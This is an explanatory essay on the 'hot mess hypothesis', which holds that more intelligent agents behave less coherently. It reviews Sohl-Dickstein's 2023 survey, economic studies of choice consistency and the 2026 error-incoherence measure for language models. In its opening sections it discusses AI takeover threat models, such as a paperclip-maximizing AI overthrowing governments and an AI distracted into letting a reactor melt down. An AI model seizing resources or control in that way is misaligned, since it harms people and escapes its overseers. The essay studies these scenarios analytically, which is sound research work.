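# The hot mess hypothesis: do more intelligent systems behave less coherently?

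## What does the hot mess hypothesis claim, and which argument is it aimed at?

The hot mess hypothesis is the claim that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Coherence here is how well an agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals, and "hot mess" is American slang for a person in obvious disorder. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed the hypothesis in a March 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. It also covers animals, people and organizations, but he proposed it because of concerns about machines. Many researchers worry about misalignment, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) that acts in ways its makers did not intend. In the best-known account of how misalignment could end in catastrophe, a machine relentlessly pursues one wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that very intelligent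 machines will behave that way.

### The argument under attack

Sohl-Dickstein sketches the argument in four steps:

1. By scaling up AI models and improving them in other ways, researchers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, whether by people or by the models themselves, will yield superintelligent machines, which far outstrip every person and every institution.
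3. These machines will be extremely effective at reaching whatever goal their makers program or train into them.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from what humans value, the result will be disastrous.

The last step rests on the idea that control over people, energy and raw materials helps with almost any plan, so a powerful enough machine has a reason to seize that control first, however modest its final aim. In the usual illustration, the owner of a paperclip company tells an AI to maximize production. A weak AI might rearrange the factory floor, but a sufficiently powerful one works out that it can make the most paperclips by overthrowing human governments and covering the planet in robotic factories. It needs no hostility towards people to do this, only an ordinary commercial instruction, great power and complete inflexibility.

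Sohl-Dickstein grants that each step in this story is plausible on its own, but he objects that the forecast depends on a chain of untested steps. He proposes examining one that researchers can test today, the step about effectiveness.

That step joins two properties, ability and coherence, that need not go together. To be extremely effective at reaching a goal, a machine needs ability, and it also needs to direct all of that ability at the goal for years, through situations that nobody foresaw during its training. A machine with the skill to overthrow a government might work on paperclips in the morning and on the company's share price in the afternoon, then sell its newly bought steel the next day. It could do plenty of harm, but it would not cover the Earth with factories. The paperclip scenario also requires what Sohl-Dickstein calls supercoherence, which he defines as "exhibiting much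 more coherent behavior than any human or human institution exhibits". He draws intelligence and coherence as the two axes of a square. He thinks most work on misalignment assumes that a superintelligent AI will be in the corner where both are highest, but he suspects that AI is heading for the corner with high intelligence and low coherence.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had noticed the same gap a few months earlier. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) starts her outline of the risk argument from the premise that superhuman AI systems will probably be "goal-directed", then objects that the term covers too much. A system can tend to bring about some outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. For example, a machine built from a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house quite reliably but never look for a strange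 new way to do it. Another of her examples is an AI that makes strategic plans for Walmart and forecasts business conditions, but doesn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers built it to behave like someone running a shop. Both machines have goals in the everyday sense, but neither pursues them as relentlessly as it would have to for the disaster in the argument's last step to follow.

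In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a complaint much like Sohl-Dickstein's. He described the idea of an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" as a hidden assumption. Defenders of the risk argument dispute that it is an assumption. One reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called it "a carefully argued conclusion". The argument for that conclusion is roughly the one Grace (2021) reconstructs: whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent numerical values to those things and maximizing them. An agent clever enough to notice its own inconsistencies would then have a reason to remove them.

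So the criticism that the argument relies on an unstated assumption applies to the four-line sketch, but less to the longer literature. Even if agents have a reason to become coherent, we still need to check whether training real systems produces coherent agents.

### The hypothesis and its first support

Sohl-Dickstein states the hypothesis as "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." This describes a tendency, so one brilliant, single-minded person would not disprove it. He supported the hypothesis with two observations before collecting any data.

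He first observed that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue goals that conflict with one another and change over time, and regularly sabotage themselves. It is also not clear to him that smarter people are more consistent than others. He then wrote that when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does something unexpected, it is almost never pursuing a clearly defined goal in place of its instructions. The behaviour is badly conceived, and it changes with small details such as the phrasing of the request or the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws a model uses to pick its next word.

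Neither observation is strong evidence on its own. The one about people makes it plausible that a highly intelligent system can also be quite incoherent, but a single species can't show a trend. The one about language models fits the hypothesis better, but it describes the models of early 2023, which may have behaved erratically just because they were not yet very good. Sohl-Dickstein needed more systematic evidence, so he asked scientists he knew to rank animals, people, organizations and models by intelligence or by coherence. He also said that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI systems, he would take it as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment was on its way.

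### What "coherence" can mean

Much of the later dispute arose because people used the word "coherence" to mean too many different things, as the 2026 LessWrong post *From drift to hot mess failures* points out. The word refers to at least five different properties.

The strictest comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares acts by their expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as

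EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o),

that is, the utility of each outcome o multiplied by its probability given the act A, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4. Walking out without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and carrying one is worth 7 either way. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 6, against 7 for taking it, and a utility maximizer takes it. An agent is coherent in this sense if a single utility function accounts for everything it chooses.

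Some patterns of choice fail the test. Grace's example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A utility function for this agent would need U(apples) > U(bananas) = U(oranges) > U(pears) > U(apples), which is impossible because U(apples) would have to be greater than itself. No real system passes the test perfectly either, since exact utility maximization takes more computation than any real system can perform. Grace therefore thinks of a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and humans some way along it.

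A looser sense of coherence requires only that an agent's goals be consistent with one another. Someone who runs a bakery, brings up two children and sings in a choir may have no single scale for trading these off, yet can still do all of them without conflict. The difference matters when comparing simple agents with clever ones. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical 2026 LessWrong post, observed that the idea of one fixed utility function suggests an entity with a specific, well-defined goal, which makes a thermostat more coherent than Google. On that reading, a drop in coherence may only mean that an agent can competently pursue more goals, and more complex ones.

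Another form of incoherence is self-sabotage. The same commenter described a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment and never learns from it. This person's goal may be simple, but their efforts at different times cancel out. Sohl-Dickstein's survey covered all three ideas (one utility function, consistent goals, no self-undermining behaviour) with a single question phrased three ways.

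Engineers who build AI agents tend to use "coherence" in another sense, to mean a system's ability to finish a long task without losing track of it. Another commenter on the critical post called the whole premise ridiculous because AI companies are competing to make models stay coherent for longer, and asked how more capable models could then be less coherent. In this sense the commenter has a point, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour cannot do a week's work.

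The last sense of coherence is getting the same result each time. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs, or complete attempts, of the same task can end differently. In 2026, researchers measured whether a model that gets a task wrong does so in the same way each time. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from differences between its runs, from 0 to 1. It applies only to failures. Sohl-Dickstein explained in a reply to critics that it is separate from how much error a model makes overall and from how consistent its successful runs are.

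A system can have one of these properties without another. A pocket calculator with a faulty circuit has no goals, yet it returns the same wrong sum every time. A commuter who tries a new route each morning varies from day to day while pursuing one fixed aim. The paperclip story depends on something close to strict, decision-theoretic coherence, sustained over a very long job. The most contested point in the debate is whether consistency across runs is a good proxy for that kind of coherence.

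### Four claims under one name

In the summer of 2025, Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, worked with researchers in the first Anthropic Fellows Program to replace the survey's opinions with measurements of language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues published the resulting paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, in February 2026, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

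Since then, people have used "the hot mess hypothesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that people judge smarter entities to be less coherent. The 2023 survey tested this claim, which could be true even if those judgments were mistaken.

A stronger claim is that a large model's errors will vary more from run to run than a small model's on the same task. Hägele and colleagues found this in some experiments and the reverse in others. They are much more confident that a model's errors become less consistent the longer it spends reasoning or acting. People often confuse the two claims, but the one about length could hold for every model even if size made no difference.

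The boldest claim is a forecast that when powerful future AI systems fail, their failures will look like industrial accidents rather than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. Sohl-Dickstein supports part of the forecast by combining the finding about length with a guess that smarter models will take on more complex tasks, which would make their errors less consistent. The rest is harder to support, because it assumes that trends in the models of 2025 will continue in systems far more capable than any person, and that a model whose wrong answers vary from run to run has no stable goal of its own.

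Readers could easily move from the weaker claims to the forecast, and the first version of the researchers' own summary made this more likely. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* records one of the summary's original headings, "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", which presented a result about the errors of existing models as if it were about the single-minded superintelligence in the risk argument. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed the heading to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They also toned down the forecast by calling their results "a piece of evidence" for it instead of "evidence".

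Hägele and colleagues restrict their 2026 forecast to goals that nobody trained the model to have. They add that an AI may still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its makers did train into it. Taken literally, the paperclip machine is such a case, since its owner asked for paperclips, so the forecast hardly applies to it. The 2023 hypothesis does apply, because it casts doubt on whether a very intelligent machine would stick to any goal so rigidly, whoever chose it.

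## What did the survey of animals, people, organizations and models find, and what does it show?

The data behind the 2023 hypothesis came from 14 scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew personally. They judged smarter animals, organizations and AI models to be less coherent, in a broad sense that mixes three of the meanings set out above. The result is fairly clear evidence of what the scientists thought, but much weaker evidence of how the animals, organizations and models behave. Economists who measured the consistency of people's choices directly found that smarter people were slightly more consistent.

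### How the survey worked

Four of the volunteers wrote lists. One named well-known machine learning models of varying capability, and the others named non-human organisms, well-known people of varying intelligence, and institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities, among them the oak tree, the ant, the US Congress and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Five volunteers then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. That makes 15 jobs for 14 people, because the volunteer who listed the organisms also sorted by intelligence. (Hägele and colleagues, who restate the design in an appendix, count 15 subjects.)

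The intelligence raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them the question was "explicitly not about competence", so they had to disregard how well an entity used its intelligence. Otherwise a rater might have ranked a clever but disorganized person lower for getting little done, and the intelligence ranking would have partly reflected coherence.

The coherence raters answered one question, phrased in three ways. They judged how far an entity's behaviour looked like an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For models, they were told to consider behaviour in use and ignore training. Training pushes a model towards a numerical target, so a rater who considered it might have called every model coherent.

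Sohl-Dickstein sensibly hid his hypothesis from the volunteers, shuffled the starting order of the list for each rater, and had other people choose the entities so that he could not pick convenient examples. Nobody ranked both attributes, so no rater could arrange one list to fit the other. The volunteers all had doctorates or were working on them, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, so they were better placed than most people to judge a language model in early 2023. But they were a small group with similar training, and even without being told the hypothesis they could still have shared an opinion on the subject, for instance that clever people are usually rather disorganized. He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results "suggestive rather than definitive".

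### What the raters reported

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the raters' rankings for each entity and plotted intelligence against coherence, with separate charts for living creatures (plants, animals and people together), organizations and models. In all three, the entities that one group of raters thought smarter were the ones the other group thought less coherent. He published the anonymized rankings and his analysis code.

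When he plotted all the groups on one chart, they did not fall on a single line. Models were far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. He thought this reflected badly on the models, which were about as incoherent as people but far less intelligent. He suggested that evolution might explain the gap, because a more intelligent animal passes on its intelligence only if it uses it to survive and breed. But he added that evolution does not reliably select for coherence, and gave the example of the peacock's tail, which helps one male compete against another but harms the species.

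Organizations were also offset from individual people. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether their internal rules let many people pursue a more coherent goal together than any one person does alone. If so, he thought, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make each model more powerful.

The comparisons between groups are the least reliable part of the survey. One rater said they had placed every organization above every individual person because organizations consist of people and they had no other way to compare the two. A reader who checked the published rankings found that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3 above the oak tree. Ranking the tree higher isn't absurd, since a tree senses light and repairs its own damage, but most people who had used GPT-3 would disagree. On the combined chart, the models seemed to rank below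 everything else in intelligence, including ants. If the raters had no good way to place models and plants on the same scale, the finding that models were less coherent than living creatures "at the same intelligence" means little. The trends within each group don't have this problem, because they depend only on how the raters ranked models against other models and creatures against other creatures.

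Sohl-Dickstein also measured how far the raters agreed with one another by comparing every pair of them by rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put a list in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The intelligence raters ordered the list in broadly similar ways, but the coherence raters often ordered it quite differently from one another.

### What did the raters mean by coherence?

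Sohl-Dickstein thought the result held despite this disagreement, because the error bars on his charts were smaller than the trend. He also said the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question measured. An invented example shows why this suspicion deserves more weight than the error bars. Six raters rank four creatures from most to least coherent. In rising order of intelligence, the creatures are an oak, an ant, a rat and a human. Three raters take coherence to mean simplicity and rank them oak, ant, rat, human. The other three consider how well each creature pursues its goals and rank them rat, oak, human, ant, an order unrelated to intelligence.

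The average positions are then 1.5 for the oak, 2 for the rat, 3 for the ant and 3.5 for the human. In the averaged ranking, intelligence and incoherence have a rank correlation of 0.8, although half of the raters saw no relation. The oak and the human are two places apart, and their error bars would be about 0.2 of a place. Small error bars therefore can't show that the raters were answering the same question.

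Several readers thought the raters had scored simplicity rather than coherence. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is thirsty, but a rat might well learn to. The rat is more coherent in the sense that matters for the risk argument, because it finds a new way to get something it needs. But the oak can seem more coherent, because a few sentences describe everything it does. A ball rolling downhill fits a single utility function even better, since physicists describe it as minimizing its potential energy, but nobody worries that it will work out a new route if someone blocks its path.

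Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related worry. He wrote that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of a crow's actions, and well-motivated actions look disordered when nobody understands them. Raters would then underrate the coherence of clever creatures like the crow, as well as overrating that of simple ones like the oak. Both mistakes would make coherence appear to fall as intelligence rises, even if the two were unrelated.

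His partial defence was that the argument that superintelligence will end in disaster uses the same vague words, so human judgments about those words seem a fair way to test it. This works only if the raters meant the same thing by "coherent" as people who make that argument, and he conceded that they may not have. He later described his definitions as "both complicated and imprecise, which is a bad combination". The three phrasings can also give different results, since a large hospital with several compatible missions scores poorly on the first and better on the second.

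Smarter entities also do more kinds of things, which gives them more ways to look disorganized. A person who leaves a window open on a cold day with the heating on looks self-sabotaging, because they could have closed it. A thermostat that runs the heating all day beside an open window wastes just as much fuel, but nobody calls it a mess, because it can't close the window. The range of possible actions matters more here than the range of surroundings. Ants live in far more habitats than sloths do, and thermostats work everywhere from spacecraft to the deep sea.

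If a wider choice of actions gives smarter agents more opportunities to work against themselves, they may sabotage themselves more often, which would partly support the hypothesis. But that does not mean they pursue their goals less well than simple agents do. The person in the example will probably notice the cold and close the window, which the thermostat cannot do.

### People and models on their own

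Sohl-Dickstein listed humans among the groups in which smarter entities were judged less coherent, but he published no chart of them alone. A reader who picked out the human entries thought they gave the hypothesis little support. The volunteer who wrote the list of people had been reluctant to name anyone as unusually stupid, so the list ran only from roughly average intelligence upwards. A narrow range makes a trend harder to see, so the weak relation among these people is poor evidence against the hypothesis. But it does mean that the trend among living creatures comes largely from comparing people with animals and plants, where the risk that judges scored simplicity rather than coherence is greatest.

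The same volunteer had also listed some fictional characters. Before anyone ranked them, Sohl-Dickstein decided to analyse them separately, in case writers give characters traits that do not go together in real life. The rankings were too noisy to interpret, evidently because there was no clear way to rank the characters and each rater made up a rule. Some raters put them among the humans, some gave them the lowest possible intelligence, and others grouped them with the organizations.

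Something similar may have happened with the models. They included ResNet-18, a small program that sorts images into categories, and it is hard to say what it would mean for such a program to undermine its own goals. A rater who has to rank it may well judge it by how simple or predictable it seems, and the large language models would then come out as the least coherent. The question barely made sense for many of the models, even though their ranking looks like the part of the survey closest to AI risk.

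Other doubts concern how far the trends extend. A commenter on Jakub's *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* objected that developers build AI very differently from how humans and animals came into being, so a chart of creatures is a poor guide to machines. The separate trend among models partly answers this, but only for the models of early 2023. The survey also included nothing smarter than the smartest people and institutions. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the relation might break down at some higher level, where an agent could examine its own behaviour and use its intelligence to become more coherent. He thought people might already be doing this when they set up organizations with a mission. One critic expected coherence to start rising only well above the average human level, but admitted disliking this belief because no experiment on existing systems could test it.

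### How the choice of entities can create a trend

The way organizations were chosen could have produced a false trend even if the raters had been perfect. A volunteer listing institutions from memory will list ones they have heard of. An organization can become well known by being very capable or by sticking firmly to its purpose, but one that does neither will probably fail or remain obscure. If so, the list leaves out organizations that are low on both, and those that remain could show a negative relation between capability and coherence that doesn't exist among organizations in general.

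Suppose nine organizations each have a score of 1, 2 or 3 for intelligence and for coherence, with one organization for every combination. The two qualities are then unrelated. Now suppose the volunteer has heard only of the organizations whose two scores add up to at least 4.

| Intelligence | Coherence of all nine | Average | Coherence of the six on the list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
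| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Among all nine organizations, the correlation between intelligence and coherence is 0. Among the six on the list it is −0.5, so the smarter organizations tend to be less coherent. This trend appears even though nobody has misjudged any organization, because dull organizations had to be coherent to get on the list and brilliant ones did not. Statisticians call this collider bias.

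Nobody knows how strongly this affected the survey, since nobody has measured how much fame depends on either quality. It may have affected the models and people as well, because Sohl-Dickstein explicitly asked for well-known ones. It is a poor explanation for the trend among plants and animals, since ants and oaks are well known for reasons that have little to do with intelligence or coherence. The mix-up with simplicity is a more likely explanation there. Finding the same trend in three very different groups is weaker evidence than two independent replications would be, because the same six people ranked coherence for all three, and each group has a plausible source of error that could have produced its trend.

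### Better ways to test the hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein ended his post with a plan for a better survey. He would recruit a broader group of raters, gather entities more systematically, and register the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. He would also give different raters different definitions of coherence, to see how the relation with intelligence changes. This last change would be the most useful, because it could show whether the trend depends on raters who think of coherence as simplicity.

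He also wanted to replace sorting with pairwise questions such as "Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?" Each rater could answer as many or as few as they liked, and could stick to subjects they knew. The answers would yield Elo scores, the ratings that chess federations use for players. In the usual chess formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

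In a survey scored this way, a gap of 200 points between two animals would mean that about 76 percent of raters would pick the higher-scoring one. An animal's position on a sorted list can't be interpreted like this, because it depends on what else is on the list.

Nobody appears to have run this larger survey. In their 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues reuse the 2023 rankings, reverse the order of the coherence ranking, and label the result "error-incoherence". The label is confusing because the 2023 raters only gave their opinion of coherence in the broad sense, and did not look at mistakes or repeated runs. Anthropic's summary of the research is clearer, and describes smarter entities as "subjectively judged to behave less coherently".

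Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be even better to replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he suggested IQ for people, brain size relative to body size for animals, and parameter count or training computation for models. He thought coherence was harder to measure, and that finding good measures would be a major research project in itself. For models, he proposed checking how much performance changes when someone slightly alters the task or the random seed used in training. For living things and organizations, he proposed identifying the resource that limits them, such as food, time or money, and calculating what share of it they use for activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the organization's mission.

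The result depends heavily on what counts as part of the mission. For example, a food bank's staff might spend 60 of their 100 weekly hours handing out food, 25 raising money and 15 on projects unrelated to food. The food bank wastes 15 percent of its time if fundraising counts as part of the mission, and 40 percent if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein mentioned fundraising, play and courtship displays as unclear cases, and hoped the overall pattern would be strong enough to hold under any reasonable choice.

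A deeper problem with applying the method to people is that it assumes the researcher knows the goal. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming an excellent chess player has pursued one aim very persistently, but on this measure every hour at the board is incoherent because it contributes nothing to survival or reproduction.

### Consistency measured in people

Economists avoid this problem by checking whether any set of preferences could explain the choices people make. This tests coherence in the strict sense of fitting one utility function, though the standard is looser than expected utility.

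Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions on a computer, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, x and y, at prices that changed from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer picked one decision at random, then one of its two accounts with equal probability, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

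Such choices can contradict each other. Suppose a woman has a budget of 100. In one decision, a point in x costs 1 and a point in y costs 2, and she takes 20 points in x and 40 in y. In another, the prices are swapped, and she takes 40 in x and 20 in y. She spends the full 100 each time, though the other combination would have cost only 80. She therefore seems to prefer the first combination in one decision and the second in the other, and no utility function can rank each above the other. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay out, the two combinations are also the same gamble, for which she paid 100 instead of 80.

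Choi and colleagues scored each person by how much all the budgets had to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. The woman in the example scores 0.8, and somebody with no contradictions scores 1. The average was 0.881, so people wasted roughly 12 percent of their budgets through inconsistency. People with less education wasted 2.6 percentage points more than people with more education, and people on low incomes wasted 3.3 points more than people on high incomes. The gap between old and young people was 5.1 points.

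Education is only a rough guide to intelligence, but 467 of the participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The correlation between test scores and consistency was 0.193, whereas the hot mess hypothesis predicts a negative correlation. The correlation is small, accounting for about 4 percent of the differences in consistency between people.

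Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, found a relationship in the same direction using a different test and a very different group, 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The trainees chose repeatedly between a fixed lottery and a sure payment that kept rising. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to the lottery should also prefer a sure $6, so a consistent person switches at most once. The quarter of trainees with the highest scores on a non-verbal IQ test were about 25 percent more likely to be consistent than the quarter with the lowest. In choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, they were about 15 percent more likely. These differences remained after Burks and colleagues adjusted for age, race, schooling, income and personality.

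The pattern also appears under the stricter standard of expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures how far a person's choices depart from that standard. People who got at least two of the three reflection questions right departed less on average than people who got at most one right, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.002). Education made little difference.

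Smarter people may also become consistent faster. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made several rounds of choices. Those whose choices fitted a utility function from the start had higher cognitive scores than the rest. Among the rest, those who had learned to choose consistently by the last round tended to score higher than those who had not, although this difference was not always statistically significant under the expected-utility standard. Sohl-Dickstein himself notes that intelligent agents might use their intelligence to become more coherent, and some people seem to do so within a single experiment, at least when the task is simple.

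Very simple behaviour can pass these tests perfectly, a weakness that the survey's critics would recognize. Someone who puts every point into account x, whatever its price, never contradicts themselves, even though they are often buying the more expensive account for no reason. Only 29 of the 1,182 Dutch participants came close to doing this. Choi and colleagues also calculated a tougher score, which penalizes anyone who puts more points into the more expensive account. The average fell to 0.733, but the differences by education, income and age were much the same. The link with ability therefore probably doesn't come from clever people using simple rules.

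A more serious limitation is that the test only covers picking points on a screen, and a person who makes 25 consistent choices there can still break a promise to themselves the same day. But the scores seem to reflect something wider. Choi and colleagues, who published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, found that each standard deviation of greater consistency in the person handling a household's finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The link remained after they accounted for income, education and attitudes to risk, though it does not prove that consistency made anyone richer.

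The truck drivers provide some evidence about behaviour over a longer period. Most of them had borrowed the cost of their training from the company, which cancelled the debt after a year's work but demanded the money from anyone who left sooner. More than half left within the year anyway. Trainees with higher IQ scores stayed longer, and Burks and colleagues found that a separate test of planning ability helped to predict who would stay. Not everyone who left was undermining their own plans, since about a quarter of departures were dismissals, and a driver who finds weeks away from home unbearable may be right to pay the debt and go.

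## How is the inconsistency of a model's errors calculated?

While the economists looked for contradictions among one person's choices, Hägele and colleagues measured how much a language model's mistakes disagree over many runs of the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from these disagreements, a much narrower idea than coherence in the broad sense. In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the subject.

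### Bias and variance

Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a 500-gram bag of flour three times and shows 510, 520 and 530 grams. The average reading is 520, so the scale is consistently about 20 grams too high. This consistent part of the error is the bias. The readings also scatter around their own average, and this inconsistent part is the variance. Statisticians square the distances, because the two parts then add up exactly to the total:

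- Error: (10² + 20² + 30²) / 3 = 466.7
- Squared bias: 20² = 400
- Variance: (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3 = 66.7

Variance makes up about 14 percent of this scale's error. Someone who didn't know the flour's true weight could still calculate the variance, but not the bias or the total error.

The full textbook formula has a third part, noise, which Pfau (2025) describes in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* as the unpredictability that remains even with a perfect model. Hägele and colleagues set noise to zero, assuming that every answer key is right. If a key contains a mistake, a model that always gives the true answer looks consistently wrong on that question.

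Machine learning researchers normally use this split to study a method of training, not a finished model. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos imagines training a new model on each of many data sets and asking all the models the same question. The bias is the error of their central answer, and the variance is how far the individual answers are from it. More flexible methods tend to have less bias but more variance, because they also learn chance patterns in their training data.

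### One model, many runs

Hägele and colleagues run a single trained model repeatedly on the same task, which changes what counts as bias. Suppose a company trains five copies of a model from different random seeds, and each copy learns a different false belief about some chemical reaction and repeats it whenever asked. In the textbook analysis, the disagreement between the copies is variance. But someone who tests only one copy sees the same mistake every time, and so measures only bias.

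Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* the general result that holding one source of randomness fixed raises the measured bias on average and lowers the measured variance by the same amount. The 2026 figures therefore can't be compared with textbook ones. A fixed model still seems the right choice for a question about risk, because a company usually gives all its users the same trained model, so they would all encounter the same false belief.

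For two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), the researchers varied the example questions in the prompt between runs. They put a few of these, with answers, before the real question, which is a common way of showing a model what is expected. They drew 10 different sets of examples and ran the model 3 times with each, for a total of 30 runs per question. To save computation on MMLU, they used only 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all.

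The variance on these benchmarks therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the model's word choice. A model that always answers A after five of the example sets and always answers B after the other five is predictable for any given prompt, but it counts as inconsistent. On the other benchmarks, the researchers repeated the same task 30 times, so error-incoherence on GPQA is not directly comparable with error-incoherence on a coding benchmark.

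The level of inconsistency also depends on how much randomness the user allows. The researchers ran Qwen3, a family of openly available models, at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. At a temperature of zero, the three runs with each example set would in principle be identical, so any inconsistency would come only from differences between the example sets.

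Thirty runs are enough to estimate the average bias and variance over a whole benchmark, but not for a single question. Hägele and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini 100 times on GPQA, repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs, and found that the averages stabilized at about 30 runs. Estimates for individual questions may take more runs to stabilize, because additional runs keep producing rare answers.

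Small samples also make the variance look too low and the bias too high. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996) reported that simple estimates based on frequencies are themselves biased. Hägele and colleagues knew of no unbiased estimators for their own quantities, but with squared distances the error is easy to calculate. The runs always lie a little closer to their own average than to the model's true average. With 30 independent runs, the variance is therefore about 3 percent too low, and if all the variation comes from the 10 example sets, it is 10 percent too low. The missing amount is added to the bias. This is too small to matter much for large differences between models.

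### Multiple-choice answers as squared distances

A multiple-choice answer isn't a number like a weight, so the researchers first turn it into a list of probabilities, one for each option. If a model picks A out of four options, its list is (1, 0, 0, 0). The simplest way to score it is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the model's list and the correct list for each option, squares these differences and adds them up. Write y for the correct list, f for the model's list in one run, and m for the average of its lists over all runs. The three quantities are then

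Error = average of ‖y − f‖²

Squared bias = ‖y − m‖²

Variance = average of ‖m − f‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of squared differences. As with the kitchen scale, the last two add up to the first.

The numbers here and below are arithmetic from the paper's definitions, not findings about real models. In an invented example, a question has one right answer, A, and one tempting wrong answer, B. The model picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Its average list is (p, 1 − p, 0, 0), which differs from the correct list by 1 − p on each of the first two options, so the squared bias is 2(1 − p)².

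For the variance, a run that ends in A lies 2(1 − p)² from the average list, and a run that ends in B lies 2p² from it. Weighting each by how often it happens gives

p × 2(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 2p² = 2p(1 − p).

The total error is 2(1 − p), and dividing the variance by it gives p, so error-incoherence on this question equals the model's accuracy. It is 0 if the model is always wrong, 0.5 if it is right half the time, and 0.9 if it is right nine times in ten.

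For a whole benchmark, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all questions and divide by the summed error:

Error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors).

Error-incoherence across several questions is their total variance divided by their total error, which can differ from the average of their separate scores. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets another right nine times in ten. The separate scores are 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. But the variances add up to 0.18 and the errors to 2.2, so the error-incoherence is 0.08. Questions with more error have more influence on the result, and questions that the model always gets right have none.

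### The KL form

For multiple-choice questions, the main results in the paper use a different score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The penalty in each run is −log f[A], the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is 0 if the model gave that answer a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and infinite if it gave 0. This is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in training language models. The split uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a list q is from a list r:

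D(r‖q) = Σ r[c] × log(r[c] / q[c]), summed over the options c.

The two parts add up exactly only if the average list is a geometric mean. For each option, the researchers average the logarithms of its probabilities over all runs, undo the logarithm, and then divide every result by their sum, Z, so that the new list adds up to 1. If g is this list, then

Bias = D(y‖g)

Variance = average of D(g‖f).

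Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, shows that the variance simplifies to −log Z.

A model that is certain of a wrong answer would have an infinite error, which would make the ratio meaningless. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability, then dividing each by the new total, which is 1 plus 10⁻¹² times the number of options. Being certain of a wrong answer then gives an error of about 27.6.

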